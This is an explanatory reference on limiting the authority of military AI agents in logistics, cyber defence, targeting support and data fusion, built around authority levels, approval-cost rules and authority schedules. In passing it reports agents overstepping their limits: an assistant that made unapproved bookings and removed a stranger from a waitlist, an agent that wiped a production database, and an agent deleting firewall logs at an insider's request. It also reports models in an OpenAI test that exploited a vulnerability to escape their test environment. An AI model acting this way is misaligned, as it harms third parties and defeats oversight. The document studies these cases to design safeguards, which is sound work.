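# Scoped authority for military AI agents in logistics, cyber defence, targeting support and data fusion

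## What these agents do and what it means to limit their authority

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as a database query, a message sender or a device command. Armed forces have begun to use agents to plan supply, defend computer networks, sort sensor data and combine intelligence. Each of these jobs includes both actions that hardly anyone would want to check by hand, such as looking up a stock level, and actions that could take a headquarters offline or inform a decision to strike.

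Scoped authority is permission to take named actions on named objects, under stated conditions and for a stated time. For example, a network-defence agent might be allowed until the end of March to disconnect any office laptop at one base if a malware detector has raised an alarm. It could not disconnect a mail server, a laptop at another base, or anything after March. Writing such limits means considering an agent's actions one at a time, which takes longer than declaring the whole agent safe or unsafe.

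Cameron Stanley runs the AI office of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In May 2026 he told a congressional subcommittee that the Department's GenAI.mil platform had deployed over 60,000 agents (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The examples he gave look up the US Code or give guidance on the law of armed conflict, so many of the 60,000 may do little more than answer questions. Still, a defence intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

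### The parts of an agent

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent into several parts. To see how they work together, suppose a supply officer asks for a way to get fuel to a forward base by Thursday. The request enters through the operator interface. An orchestrator, the control loop that runs the system, passes it to the model, which interprets the request and picks a first step. That might be calling a tool that queries the fuel inventory. The model uses the result to pick the next step. Memory holds what the agent has found so far and may carry it over to the next officer's shift. The orchestrator may also give part of the work, such as checking the weight limits of bridges, to a sub-agent, which is another instance of the system with its own task.

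An agent picks its own steps, and some of them can change things outside it. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a law firm's digest of security advice from government cyber agencies, gives editing files, filling in forms and pressing buttons as examples. A route calculator, by contrast, only displays advice. It takes the inputs its programmer listed, runs the same procedure every time and draws a route on a map, and nothing else happens until a person acts on it.

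The boundary is blurry, and Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. To an officer, an agent with read-only tools looks much like the route calculator, but the agent chooses which information to retrieve. Richard and colleagues argue that this choice already gives the agent some decision rights, because the commander reasons from whatever it retrieved.

TechInformed notes that some systems create sub-agents that carry out subtasks without continuous human intervention. If a limit names only the parent agent, a sub-agent with its own tools and permissions may fall outside it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, also raises the prior question of whether the task needs an agent. Dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

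### Four kinds of work

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one type of military AI often does not apply to another. For example, a facial-recognition system may be biased in how it recognises faces, while a system that processes intercepted radio may misinterpret a local dialect. Limits on authority have the same problem, since a limit that suits a fuel-planning agent may be useless for software that ranks targets.

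Logistics agents track what units have and need, and propose ways to close the gap. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, built dozens of apps during the war with Iran in 2026. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes one that summarizes the last 24 hours of movements, including how many ran late, in about 15 seconds. The command's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, estimated that this used to take four or five people hours. Another app picks out diplomatic cables relevant to bases and overflight rights. Both apps read and summarize, whereas Richard and colleagues sketch a more independent agent that notices when a unit has finished its task and proposes a new assignment before anyone asks.

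Cyber-defence agents watch a network for intruders, investigate, and in some designs respond. The response may be a quarantine, which cuts one computer off from the network except for its management channel, or network isolation, which cuts off a whole segment or site. In April 2026 US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for cyber work. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes how the task force has since mapped out a full Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts, and trains them in a sandbox, a closed test environment, before letting them into the Army's network. A separate programme, Project Griffin, focuses on the response. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, spoke in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) of "an autonomous response within prescribed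 parameters of a human operator". Agents are attractive because they can save time. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain says that an agent his team built cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

Targeting-support agents work on tracks, which are series of sensor detections that software or analysts judge to come from one object. An agent may label a track, rank it against others or nominate it as a target. Engagement, the use of a weapon against a target, is a separate step, and rules on autonomy in weapons apply to it directly. The main US platform for targeting support is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which identifies and categorizes potential targets. Stanley testified that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks and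 had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also said that the time to synchronize targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably describe different steps, but Stanley does not say which.

Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Wood and colleagues doubt that such an arrangement is enough. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reporters say scores individuals on the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Wood and colleagues warn that even when a person makes the whole decision, the way a system presents its recommendation can make that person more likely to accept it.

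Data-fusion agents combine separate sources. Maven also does this, putting satellite imagery, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence into one interface. More than 100,000 personnel used it as of September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*); Stanley's figure in May was over 50,000. The fused product can be more sensitive than any of its sources. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave MeriTalk a hypothetical case in which an AI system holds maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness data and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is a list of vulnerabilities that no single document contained. This matters for releasability (whether information may go to a particular foreign partner), because clearing each source does not clear the conclusion.

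### Ability, permission and independence

Arguments about military agents often confuse what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and how independently it acts. For example, a network-defence agent logged in with an administrator's account can switch off every machine on the base, but its orders may allow it only to quarantine workstations. It might do that on its own or need a watch officer's approval first.

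An agent's ability comes from its model and from the tools and accounts that engineers connect to it. Its permission comes from whoever has authority over the network. Its independence depends on whether a person reviews its choices before they take effect. A better model therefore makes the agent more capable but doesn't permit it to do more. Adding an approval step makes the agent less independent but doesn't reduce what the administrator's account can do.

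Limiting an AI agent's permissions in writing does not remove its abilities. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live production database, which it had the means to do whatever its instructions were. The US standards institute NIST is treating permission as an engineering subject of its own. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asks how an organization should identify its agents and how existing access standards might need to change.

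The Army's public statements show how easily the three are confused. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, says that his agents are "only allowed to do so much", which is about permission. He also says, according to MeriTalk, that the task force keeps asking which tasks an agent can handle alone and which a person still has to check, which is about independence. He says all the work has a human in the loop for now, but he plans to reduce the guardrails step by step. That could mean letting agents do more things or letting them do the same things unchecked. These changes carry different risks, and a commander should have to say which one is planned.

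### Four stages of automation

Independence is not a single quantity either. An older scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, put automation on one line of ten steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages instead:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
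4. carrying it out

Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. A network-defence agent might collect logs and detect an intruder automatically. It might also choose and carry out the quarantine of a single workstation by itself, but only propose isolating the whole site and leave the rest to a person. An agent that ranks sensor tracks could be fully automatic in collection and analysis, suggest an order of priority at the third stage, and have no part in the fourth. A single rating of such an agent's autonomy would be wrong for most of what it does.

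Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A planner who no longer gathers road reports herself has less information for checking a recommended route.

The model predates language-model agents by two decades and fits them imperfectly. An agent passes through all four stages many times within one job, since it chooses and then carries out each database query. The model has no separate stage for learning, but an agent that keeps memory between sessions may behave differently a month later, which is one reason agents are hard to test.

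### Seven authority levels

The four stages describe a system, but someone setting limits on it also needs a list of settings to choose from. The seven settings below are this reference's own working terms, not military doctrine. They are ordered from least to most discretion, and the examples imagine an agent that helps with office mail and appointments.

| Authority level | What the agent may do | Everyday example |
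|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing: the action is closed to it | It has no way into the payroll account |
| Read | Look up information | It opens the calendar to see who is free |
| Recommend | Suggest an action for a person to take | It proposes Tuesday at ten for a meeting |
| Prepare | Assemble everything the action needs, short of doing it | It writes the invitation and leaves it in the drafts folder |
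| Act after approval | Do it once an authorized person accepts | It sends the invitation when its owner clicks to approve |
| Act unless stopped | Give notice, wait a stated time, then do it | It warns that it will cancel an unused room booking at five, and does so if nobody objects |
| Act and report | Do it, then tell someone | It files newsletters in a folder and lists them at the end of the day |

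Each of an agent's actions has its own level, and the office agent's actions span all seven. An authority schedule lists each of a real agent's actions in a table, with its level, conditions, approver and expiry date.

"Prepare" and "act after approval" look alike on a screen but differ in who can act. Under "prepare", the agent cannot send the invitation, so its owner sends it from her own account. Under "act after approval", the agent can send it, but only after the invitation passes an approval gate. This is the point at which software holds an action until an authorized person accepts or rejects it. The gate is the only safeguard, so if it fails, the invitation goes out without approval.

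Military writing mostly uses two phrases for these levels of authority. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, which corresponds to "act after approval". "Recommend" and "prepare" are stricter, because the person also performs the action. A human "on the loop" watches and can stop the action, which corresponds to "act unless stopped". "Act and report" counts as on the loop only if the action lasts long enough for someone to interrupt it. Otherwise, the person can at best undo it.

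Some contractors want to move from the first arrangement to the second. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) gives that shift its own heading in a plan for teams of military planning agents. Tadross and Jonker write for Scale AI, which builds such agents for the Department, so they have a commercial interest in the plan.

### Agent Network

The most prominent current case is Agent Network, which the Department of War launched on June 25, 2026. It is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's January 2026 AI strategy. Its wide remit covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

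According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders within seconds. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The builders are Palantir, whose earlier command-and-control work underpins Maven, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting. It says the agents will recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that staff now coordinate by hand.

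The Department also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In the vocabulary above, scanning is "read" and presenting options is "recommend". The strike is harder to classify because of the word "autonomously". The Department's statement would be true of an agent with no connection to any weapon, which has the strike withheld. It would also be true of an agent that selects a target, prepares the strike and launches it when an officer clicks to approve. That agent has the strike at "act after approval", so the decision depends much more on the officer's few seconds of attention.

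MeriTalk also describes the people in this arrangement as having "supervisory roles", which sounds closer to being on the loop than to being in charge of every decision. Each description could be true of different actions, but the release does not list them. An outsider therefore cannot tell, for example, whether an agent may redirect a drone for a second look without asking, or drop a weak option before the commander sees it.

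## How to decide which actions need approval

To fill in an authority schedule, someone has to give each of an agent's actions one of the seven levels. The hardest part is deciding where a person's approval is worth the delay. The work goes in this order:

1. List every action the agent's tools allow, including those nobody intends.
2. Mark the actions that law, orders or policy reserve for a person.
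3. Score the rest on reversibility, reach, time available, quality of evidence and who bears the harm.
4. Give each action an authority level.
5. Name the approver, the conditions and the expiry date.

Richard and colleagues call the agent that proposes new tasks for free units a force-allocation system. Suppose its builders have also given it a tool that sends the reassignment orders.

### Listing what the tools allow

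The list of possible actions should start from the agent's tools and the accounts those tools use, because the agent's job description covers only what its builders had in mind. For example, the account that sends reassignment orders may also be able to cancel orders, change their start times, or send them to units in a neighbouring command. These actions should be on the list even if nobody expects the agent to take them.

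GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a civilian case in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes in Australia. The assistant made unapproved changes so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A list of actions needing approval that contained only "book a class" would not have covered either action.

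A person can also prompt the agent to take an unintended action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. That agent's list should therefore have included "delete any file" from the start.

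The same guidance recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method, for finding such actions. For each action, an analyst asks what harm could follow if the system omits it, performs it in the wrong circumstances, performs it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. The question about timing is the most useful for a reassignment order, because an order that is otherwise sensible may be disastrous an hour before an attack.

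No schedule of actions will be complete. Richard and colleagues point out that planners can document the units under command and the agent's data feeds, but not every reassignment the agent might build from them. Authority for any action missing from the schedule should therefore be withheld by default.

Even that default assumes that the agent can do only what its tools allow. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models found and exploited an unknown software vulnerability, left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, so the result doesn't show how a deployed agent would normally behave. But it does mean that an agent skilled at hacking may be able to do more than its list of tools suggests.

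### Actions reserved for a person

Some actions need no scoring because law, orders or policy already determine who decides. If a rule requires a person's approval, the highest level of authority the agent can have is "act after approval". If a rule requires a person to perform the action, the highest level is "prepare".

The Department of War's new software rules, in force since September 8, 2026, require human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An agent that edits a firewall's code can therefore have at most "act after approval" authority for those edits. The rules also bar developers from entering non-public departmental information into generative AI services, unless those services run on the Department's own systems and have its approval.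 Authority to send such information to any other service is therefore withheld from an agent that helps those developers.

Rules on weapons are harder to apply. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the 2023 US directive, which requires autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this phrase doesn't refer to specific actions, a legal adviser has to work out which tool calls count as the use of force, and whether nominating a target does, for example.

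The set of actions reserved for human approval can also change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive. Two months earlier the Pentagon had approved a revised targeting doctrine. According to Bloomberg reporters who saw the doctrine, it envisions systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). It describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is consistent with the doctrine if the AI-initiated systems belong to a later stage.

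Each reserved row of a schedule should therefore give the name and date of the rule behind it, so that the schedule's owner knows which rows to reopen when the rule changes. Relaxing a rule only removes the ceiling on the action's level, so the action must still be scored like any other and may well stay at the same level.

### Scoring the rest

Scoring actions only by type, with one level for messages, another for deletions and another for unit moves, can give the same score to actions with very different risks. In an example from Richard and colleagues, a force-allocation agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main effort, the force whose task matters most to the operation, one hour before that force goes into action. A screening unit watches for the enemy, so removing it leaves the main effort exposed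 when it is most vulnerable.

Both are unit reassignments, made with the same tool and in the same format. Richard and colleagues use the example against a common testing method, which would put the two in one class and test only one of them. A schedule that has a single row for "reassign a unit" makes the same mistake. The five scores separate them, as in this illustrative comparison:

| Score | Moving the maintenance unit | Removing the screening unit |
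|---|---|---|
| Reversibility: whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action | The unit can drive back within hours | Nobody can restore the screen before the attack |
| Reach: how many people, machines or operations one action affects | Vehicles awaiting repair in one area | The main effort and everything that depends on it |
| Time available for a decision | Probably several hours | Less than an hour |
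| Quality of evidence | Repair backlogs that the agent reads directly | Enemy positions and a commander's plan, which it may know only in part |
| Who bears the harm | Crews who wait longer for repairs | Soldiers who may be attacked without warning |

The time needed to reverse an action has to be compared with how soon it could cause harm. A commander can order a screening unit back at any time, but the order is useless if the enemy arrives before the unit returns.

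The schedule then needs separate rows for the two moves, and the software needs a data field that records which units are supporting the main effort so that it can apply the right row. Someone has to keep that field up to date. If no such field exists, every reassignment should get the stricter level.

Some experimental evidence supports looking beyond the type of action. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) tested AI agents in the beer distribution game, in which each firm in a supply chain orders stock from the next. Firms far from the customer did better when their agents had more autonomy, while firms close to the customer did worse. Every firm makes the same kind of decision, so the difference came from its position in the chain. But the overall link between autonomy and cost was weak, and the test was a simulation.

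### When approval is worth its cost

For an action that nobody has reserved, approval makes sense if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let p be the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and r the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches. Let c be the burden of one review, and L the loss from delaying a right action.

Without approval, the agent carries out every proposal. The expected cost is:

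p × H

With approval, the reviewer misses a share 1 − r of the wrong proposals, so an expected harm of p × (1 − r) × H remains. Right proposals turn up with probability 1 − p, and each of them loses L. Every proposal, right or wrong, costs c to review. The expected cost is now:

p × (1 − r) × H + (1 − p) × L + c

Approval is the better choice when this sum is smaller than p × H. Subtracting p × (1 − r) × H from both sides gives the rule:

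**p × r × H > (1 − p) × L + c**

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the price of preventing it.

Suppose 5% of the agent's proposals to move maintenance units are wrong, and a wrong move wastes 40 hours of work. The duty officer catches 80% of the wrong ones. Each review takes 0.25 hours, and waiting for it loses one hour of work when the move is right. On average, review then prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 hours of waste per proposal and uses up 0.95 × 1 + 0.25 = 1.2 hours, so requiring approval saves a small amount, 0.4 hours per proposal. If a wrong move wasted only 20 hours, review would prevent 0.8 hours of waste, less than the 1.2 hours it uses up, and the agent should act without approval.

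Solving the rule for p gives the error rate above which approval pays:

p > (L + c) ÷ (r × H + L)

In the example, the threshold error rate is 1.25 ÷ 33, or about 3.8%. This form is often more useful because testers can tell whether an agent's error rate is clearly above or below a threshold long before they can measure it exactly. If the plausible range for the error rate includes the threshold, the action should still require approval until testing has narrowed the range.

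The scores from the previous step supply the inputs. Reversibility and reach determine H, the time available determines L, and the quality of the evidence affects p. r depends on the reviewer, and how well people catch such errors is a large, separate question.

L also depends partly on the approver. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a blocked task as incurring a penalty for every period until the human answers. A longer queue for an officer's approval therefore increases the penalty for each waiting task, and each new approval gate lengthens that queue. In the same model, the agent can search for the missing information before asking, and the best policy is to ask only after a set number of searches have failed. This suggests letting the agent check the latest readiness report before it asks the officer.

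*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule, under which the agent should hand over a decision if its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of human labour to the cost of an error. This is the rule above, assuming a perfect reviewer (r = 1) and no loss from delay (L = 0). With the maintenance figures, the simpler rule requires approval whenever the error rate exceeds 0.6%, whereas the full rule requires it only above 3.8%.

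The sources also differ on who applies the threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, the agent compares the threshold with its own confidence, and the expected loss rises as that confidence departs from its actual accuracy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The two approaches can be combined if the people who set the threshold take p from test records and let the agent's own doubts add an approval but never remove one.

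### From the rule to an authority level

The rule separates actions that need approval from those that don't, but each group includes more than one level of authority. For actions that need approval, "act after approval" is the fastest level. "Prepare" is safer when nobody trusts the approval gate, and "recommend" suits actions where the person should think the problem through before seeing a finished order.

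If an action doesn't need approval, the choice is between "act unless stopped" and "act and report". A notice period is a weak kind of review, so the same calculation applies. Suppose the agent announces each maintenance move half an hour in advance. An officer who happens to be watching stops 30% of the wrong moves, the delay loses half an hour of work on each correct move, and the review takes three minutes of the officer's time. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.7 × 40 + 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05, or about 1.9 hours per move. The expected loss is 2.0 hours for "act and report" and 1.6 for "act after approval", so the notice period achieves very little in this case.

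The 30% figure is the most worrying. Under "act unless stopped", an officer's silence counts as consent, even if she is asleep.

### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule assumes that a reviewer never rejects a correct proposal, but real reviewers sometimes do. Suppose the duty officer wrongly rejects one correct move in ten, and each rejection leaves a unit idle for ten hours. That adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 hours to the time lost to review, raising it from 1.2 to about 2.2 hours. Review still prevents only 1.6 hours of waste, so requiring approval now loses more time than it saves.

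In the model in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent close to the end of its task should pass it to a senior only if the senior is more likely to be right, and by enough to justify escalating. If the agent is right 95% of the time and the senior 90%, escalation makes things worse even if it has no other drawback. Unlike the senior in that model, an approver accepts or rejects a proposal and doesn't redo the work, but it is still worth checking whether the approving officer knows more about the decision than the agent does.

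Some harms should never be traded off. If H stands for civilians killed in an unlawful strike, the rule would still let a large enough L outweigh them, and a commander under time pressure can always come up with a large L. The law of armed conflict does require commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but they have to make that judgement for each attack, and a figure set months earlier can't replace it. Actions that risk such harms belong with the reserved ones, even if no regulation lists them.

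A similar problem arises when one party gains from speed and another is harmed. The gym assistant's user got a class, but a stranger lost a place in the queue. Weighing the gain against the loss ignores that the stranger never agreed. In a military setting, the harmed party may be a neighbouring unit or a coalition partner. Someone with authority over both sides should approve the action, or it should wait until both have agreed.

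Sometimes nobody can estimate the values. An enemy who learns what misleads the agent can cause errors when they matter most, and the error probability p measured in peacetime tests then means very little. The need for approval may also depend on whether a catastrophic error happens once in ten thousand actions or once in a million, and no feasible test will distinguish the two. In such cases, it is more honest to require approval because the harm would be unbearable, and to say so in the schedule, than to guess p and make the result look more precise than it is.

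### Harm that arises from a sequence

A schedule sets the approval requirement for each action separately, so it can miss harm that arises only from several actions together. Suppose the force-allocation agent moves a maintenance company out of the northern support area on Monday, another on Tuesday and the last on Wednesday. Each move is sensible given that day's backlog, but by Thursday nobody in the north can repair a tank. An officer who reviewed each move separately would have had no reason to refuse any of them.

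This is why Richard and colleagues focus evaluation on the trajectory, the whole path an agent follows through its tools, memory and sub-agents. In one of their scenarios, a planning system assigns supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three sub-agents. Each returns a valid plan, but the plans may assume different positions and timings for the same forces. The fault arises only when the orchestrator combines the plans. Staff officers used to combine them, and they checked each other's work as they talked.

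Errors also accumulate. If each of ten steps had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, about 18% of sequences would contain at least one error. An agent's steps are not independent, because each uses the results of the last, so a mistake in the first step can spoil the other nine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences, which can turn minor errors into major ones.

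The conditions column of a schedule can address part of this. It can cap the number of moves in a day, and it can require, for example, that each support area still has at least one maintenance company afterwards. Both conditions need software that keeps count across steps and sub-agents.

Another option is to have a person approve the combined plan before the agent starts, so that she can see conflicts that separate approvals would hide. Her approval covers only the plan she saw, so if the agent changes a step halfway through, it must send her the new version for approval.

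### How published schemes draw the line

On May 1, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published joint guidance, often called the Five Eyes guidance. It tells organizations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact actions. It lists system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions where an error has serious consequences. Requests to delete logs should also require human approval, which would have stopped the insider in the patching scenario.

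Likelihood, impact and reversibility correspond roughly to p and H. The guidance does not weigh the loss from delay, which is reasonable for an office but less so for a headquarters under attack. It suggests having several agents approve actions of moderate stakes and adding a human when the stakes are high, which could save officers a lot of time. But agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, so three approvals may be little safer than one.

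The guidance also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It probably still calls for approval of high-impact actions because an agent with a low-risk task can reach high-risk actions through its tools, and the approval gate stops it there. On that reading, targeting support falls outside what the six agencies recommend, however many gates it has. The US programmes for targeting and battle management have clearly gone further. The Australian agency's notice of July 2026 is similarly cautious to the guidance, recommending that autonomy grow only as confidence and assurance mature.

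In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose that armed forces set autonomy separately for each function of a system, as Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest. They are affiliated with the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity. Under their proposal, systems that combine intelligence or classify sensor data could have more latitude, while designating and engaging targets would require immediate human evaluation and approval.

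This approach puts the strictest control where the harm is greatest, but it is less convincing about the functions it gives more freedom. Classification and data fusion happen early in the process, yet they can have greater consequences than that suggests. A misclassified vehicle can become a nominated target, and the officer who approves the strike may never see the raw sensor data. Fused intelligence can be more sensitive than its sources.

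Annett and Giordano accept that human involvement causes delay, but argue that the delay allows more accurate discernment. In the rule's terms, they claim that r is high enough to justify L. That may be true when an officer has ten minutes and the relevant imagery, but it is hard to believe when the officer has ten seconds and a queue.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general rule under which an agent must escalate if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action costs more than a spending limit. The rule is easy to program and doesn't require anyone to estimate H. But it treats all irreversible actions alike. The book counts sending an email as irreversible, so a routine message to a supply depot would need a person's approval just as a strike order would. The rule also doesn't account for how many people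 an action affects, so an action affecting thousands could pass all three tests. Removing the screening unit might well pass, because the agent is confident, the order can be countermanded, and sending it costs nothing.

### The authority schedule

Once an action has its level, the schedule should name an approver rather than rely on a login record. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether someone validly granted the authority. The approver should be listed by post, such as duty logistics officer, so that the responsibility passes on when people rotate. The holder must have authority over the units that the action affects. For example, a logistics officer can release a maintenance company, but only the commander responsible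 for the main effort can give up its screen.

The conditions specify when the level applies and what happens otherwise. They should also cover what happens if an approver doesn't answer. For an action at "act after approval", the agent has to treat no answer as a refusal.

An expiry date forces someone to review the row. Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions and a named owner for any uncertainty that testing can't remove. The authority should therefore also end early after events such as a new model, a new tool or a change in the agent's task.

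A blank schedule looks like this:

| Action and objects | Authority level | Conditions | Approver | Basis | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | | |

The "basis" column holds either the rule that reserves the action or the reasoning behind its score. Here is the row for the maintenance moves, with invented details:

| Action and objects | Authority level | Conditions | Approver | Basis | Expiry date |
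|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reassignment order to any of the theatre's six maintenance companies | Act after approval | The company has no task in support of the main effort. Its status report is less than six hours old. Each support area keeps at least one company. The agent sends at most two such orders in 24 hours. If any condition fails, the level drops to "recommend". If nobody answers within an hour, the proposal lapses. | Duty logistics officer, theatre headquarters, with the agreement of the area that loses the company | No reservation applies. Error rate in exercises was 5%, above the 3.8% at which approval pays. | December 31, 2026, or earlier if the model, the tools or the agent's task change |

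## Logistics: recommending a route without sending it

The supply officer from the earlier example needs to get fuel to a forward base by Thursday. The agent that plans her convoy is allowed to look up information, compare routes and draft the movement order, which tells drivers and escorts where to go and when, but it is not allowed to send the order.

### From the request to a draft order

The agent first checks how much fuel the base has, how fast the base uses it, and which depots can spare some. It then looks up road conditions, including closures and bridge weight limits, and reports of threats such as recent ambushes and drone sightings. All of these lookups are at the "read" level.

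Next, the agent generates routes that a loaded tanker can use, estimates the travel time and chance of attack for each, and ranks them. This is "recommend". It then fills in a movement order for the top route, with vehicles, departure time, checkpoints and escort, which is "prepare". It saves the draft and stops. The officer changes whatever she likes and sends the order from her own account, using a tool the agent doesn't have.

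*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the Brazilian armed forces, though it is so far only a proposal. The agent would query maps, weather forecasts and reports on dangerous areas, and present alternative routes with the advantages and risks of each. The officer could trace every recommendation to its sources. This is important because an officer who sees only "take route B" can't tell that the threat report behind it is three days old.

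Preparing an order can easily turn into carrying it out. If the agent reserves six trucks in the motor pool's booking system to make its draft accurate, nobody else can use those trucks. If it saves the draft in a folder that the escort company can open, someone may act on it. The agent should reserve nothing while drafting, and only the officer should be able to see the draft.

### Why sending is a separate authority

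A recommendation doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Once the convoy is ordered to move, drivers have to take fuel tankers down a road where people may shoot at them, and the escorts can't protect another convoy that day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that planners may also have to coordinate with each commander whose area the trucks cross. An agent that sends the order before they do could route the convoy through an area that friendly artillery is about to shell.

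Sending also reveals the plan. Each recipient has a copy of the route and the time, and the enemy may intercept the message or capture someone's phone. The officer can cancel the convoy, but she can't take back what the enemy has learned. Sending is therefore hard to reverse, even if no truck has moved.

### Queries that give the route away

An agent can disclose a route without sending any order. Suppose it asks a commercial map service for driving times from the depot to the base along three roads. The service's logs may then contain the origin, the destination and all three candidate routes. If the agent then asks a weather service about fog at five points on one of those roads at 4 a.m. on Thursday, the query reveals which route the agent prefers and when the trucks will pass. Asking a civilian haulier for a quote also reveals the load.

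An adversary can break into the systems of the companies that run these services, or buy their data, even if the companies themselves aren't hostile. Braga and colleagues point out that each new access permission an agent receives also adds to the attack surface. The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China’s new military AI logistics are themselves targets* argues that China's armed forces add weak points by relying on commercial supply chains and civilian software.

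A rule against transmitting the route also has to cover queries, because a query can reveal the route. One test is whether the agent would have sent the same query if the convoy had been going somewhere else. A request for the weather across the whole theatre passes, while a request about fog at five points on one road fails. The agent needs maps of the whole region on the military's own servers, where it can calculate routes without querying an outside service. It should also download the weather at fixed hours, since downloading it only before a convoy would reveal when the convoy leaves.

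A stored map may not show a bridge that closed this morning. If an officer thinks an outdated map is more dangerous than a leak, she can approve a specific outside query. The schedule should have a separate row for these queries, with a stricter level than "read", because they send information as well as retrieve it.

### Ranking the routes

Suppose the agent finds three routes. A simple way to compare them is to convert the risk of attack into hours and add it to the travel time:

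score = travel time + chance of attack × hours lost per attack

The agent recommends the route with the lowest score. The hours lost per attack are a weight for how bad an attack would be compared with a delay. The table shows the scores for two weights.

| Route | Travel time | Chance of attack | Score if an attack counts as 50 hours | Score if an attack counts as 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
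| A | 3 hours | 4% | 5.0 | **3.8** |
| B | 4 hours | 1% | **4.5** | 4.2 |
| C | 5 hours | 0.5% | 5.25 | 5.1 |

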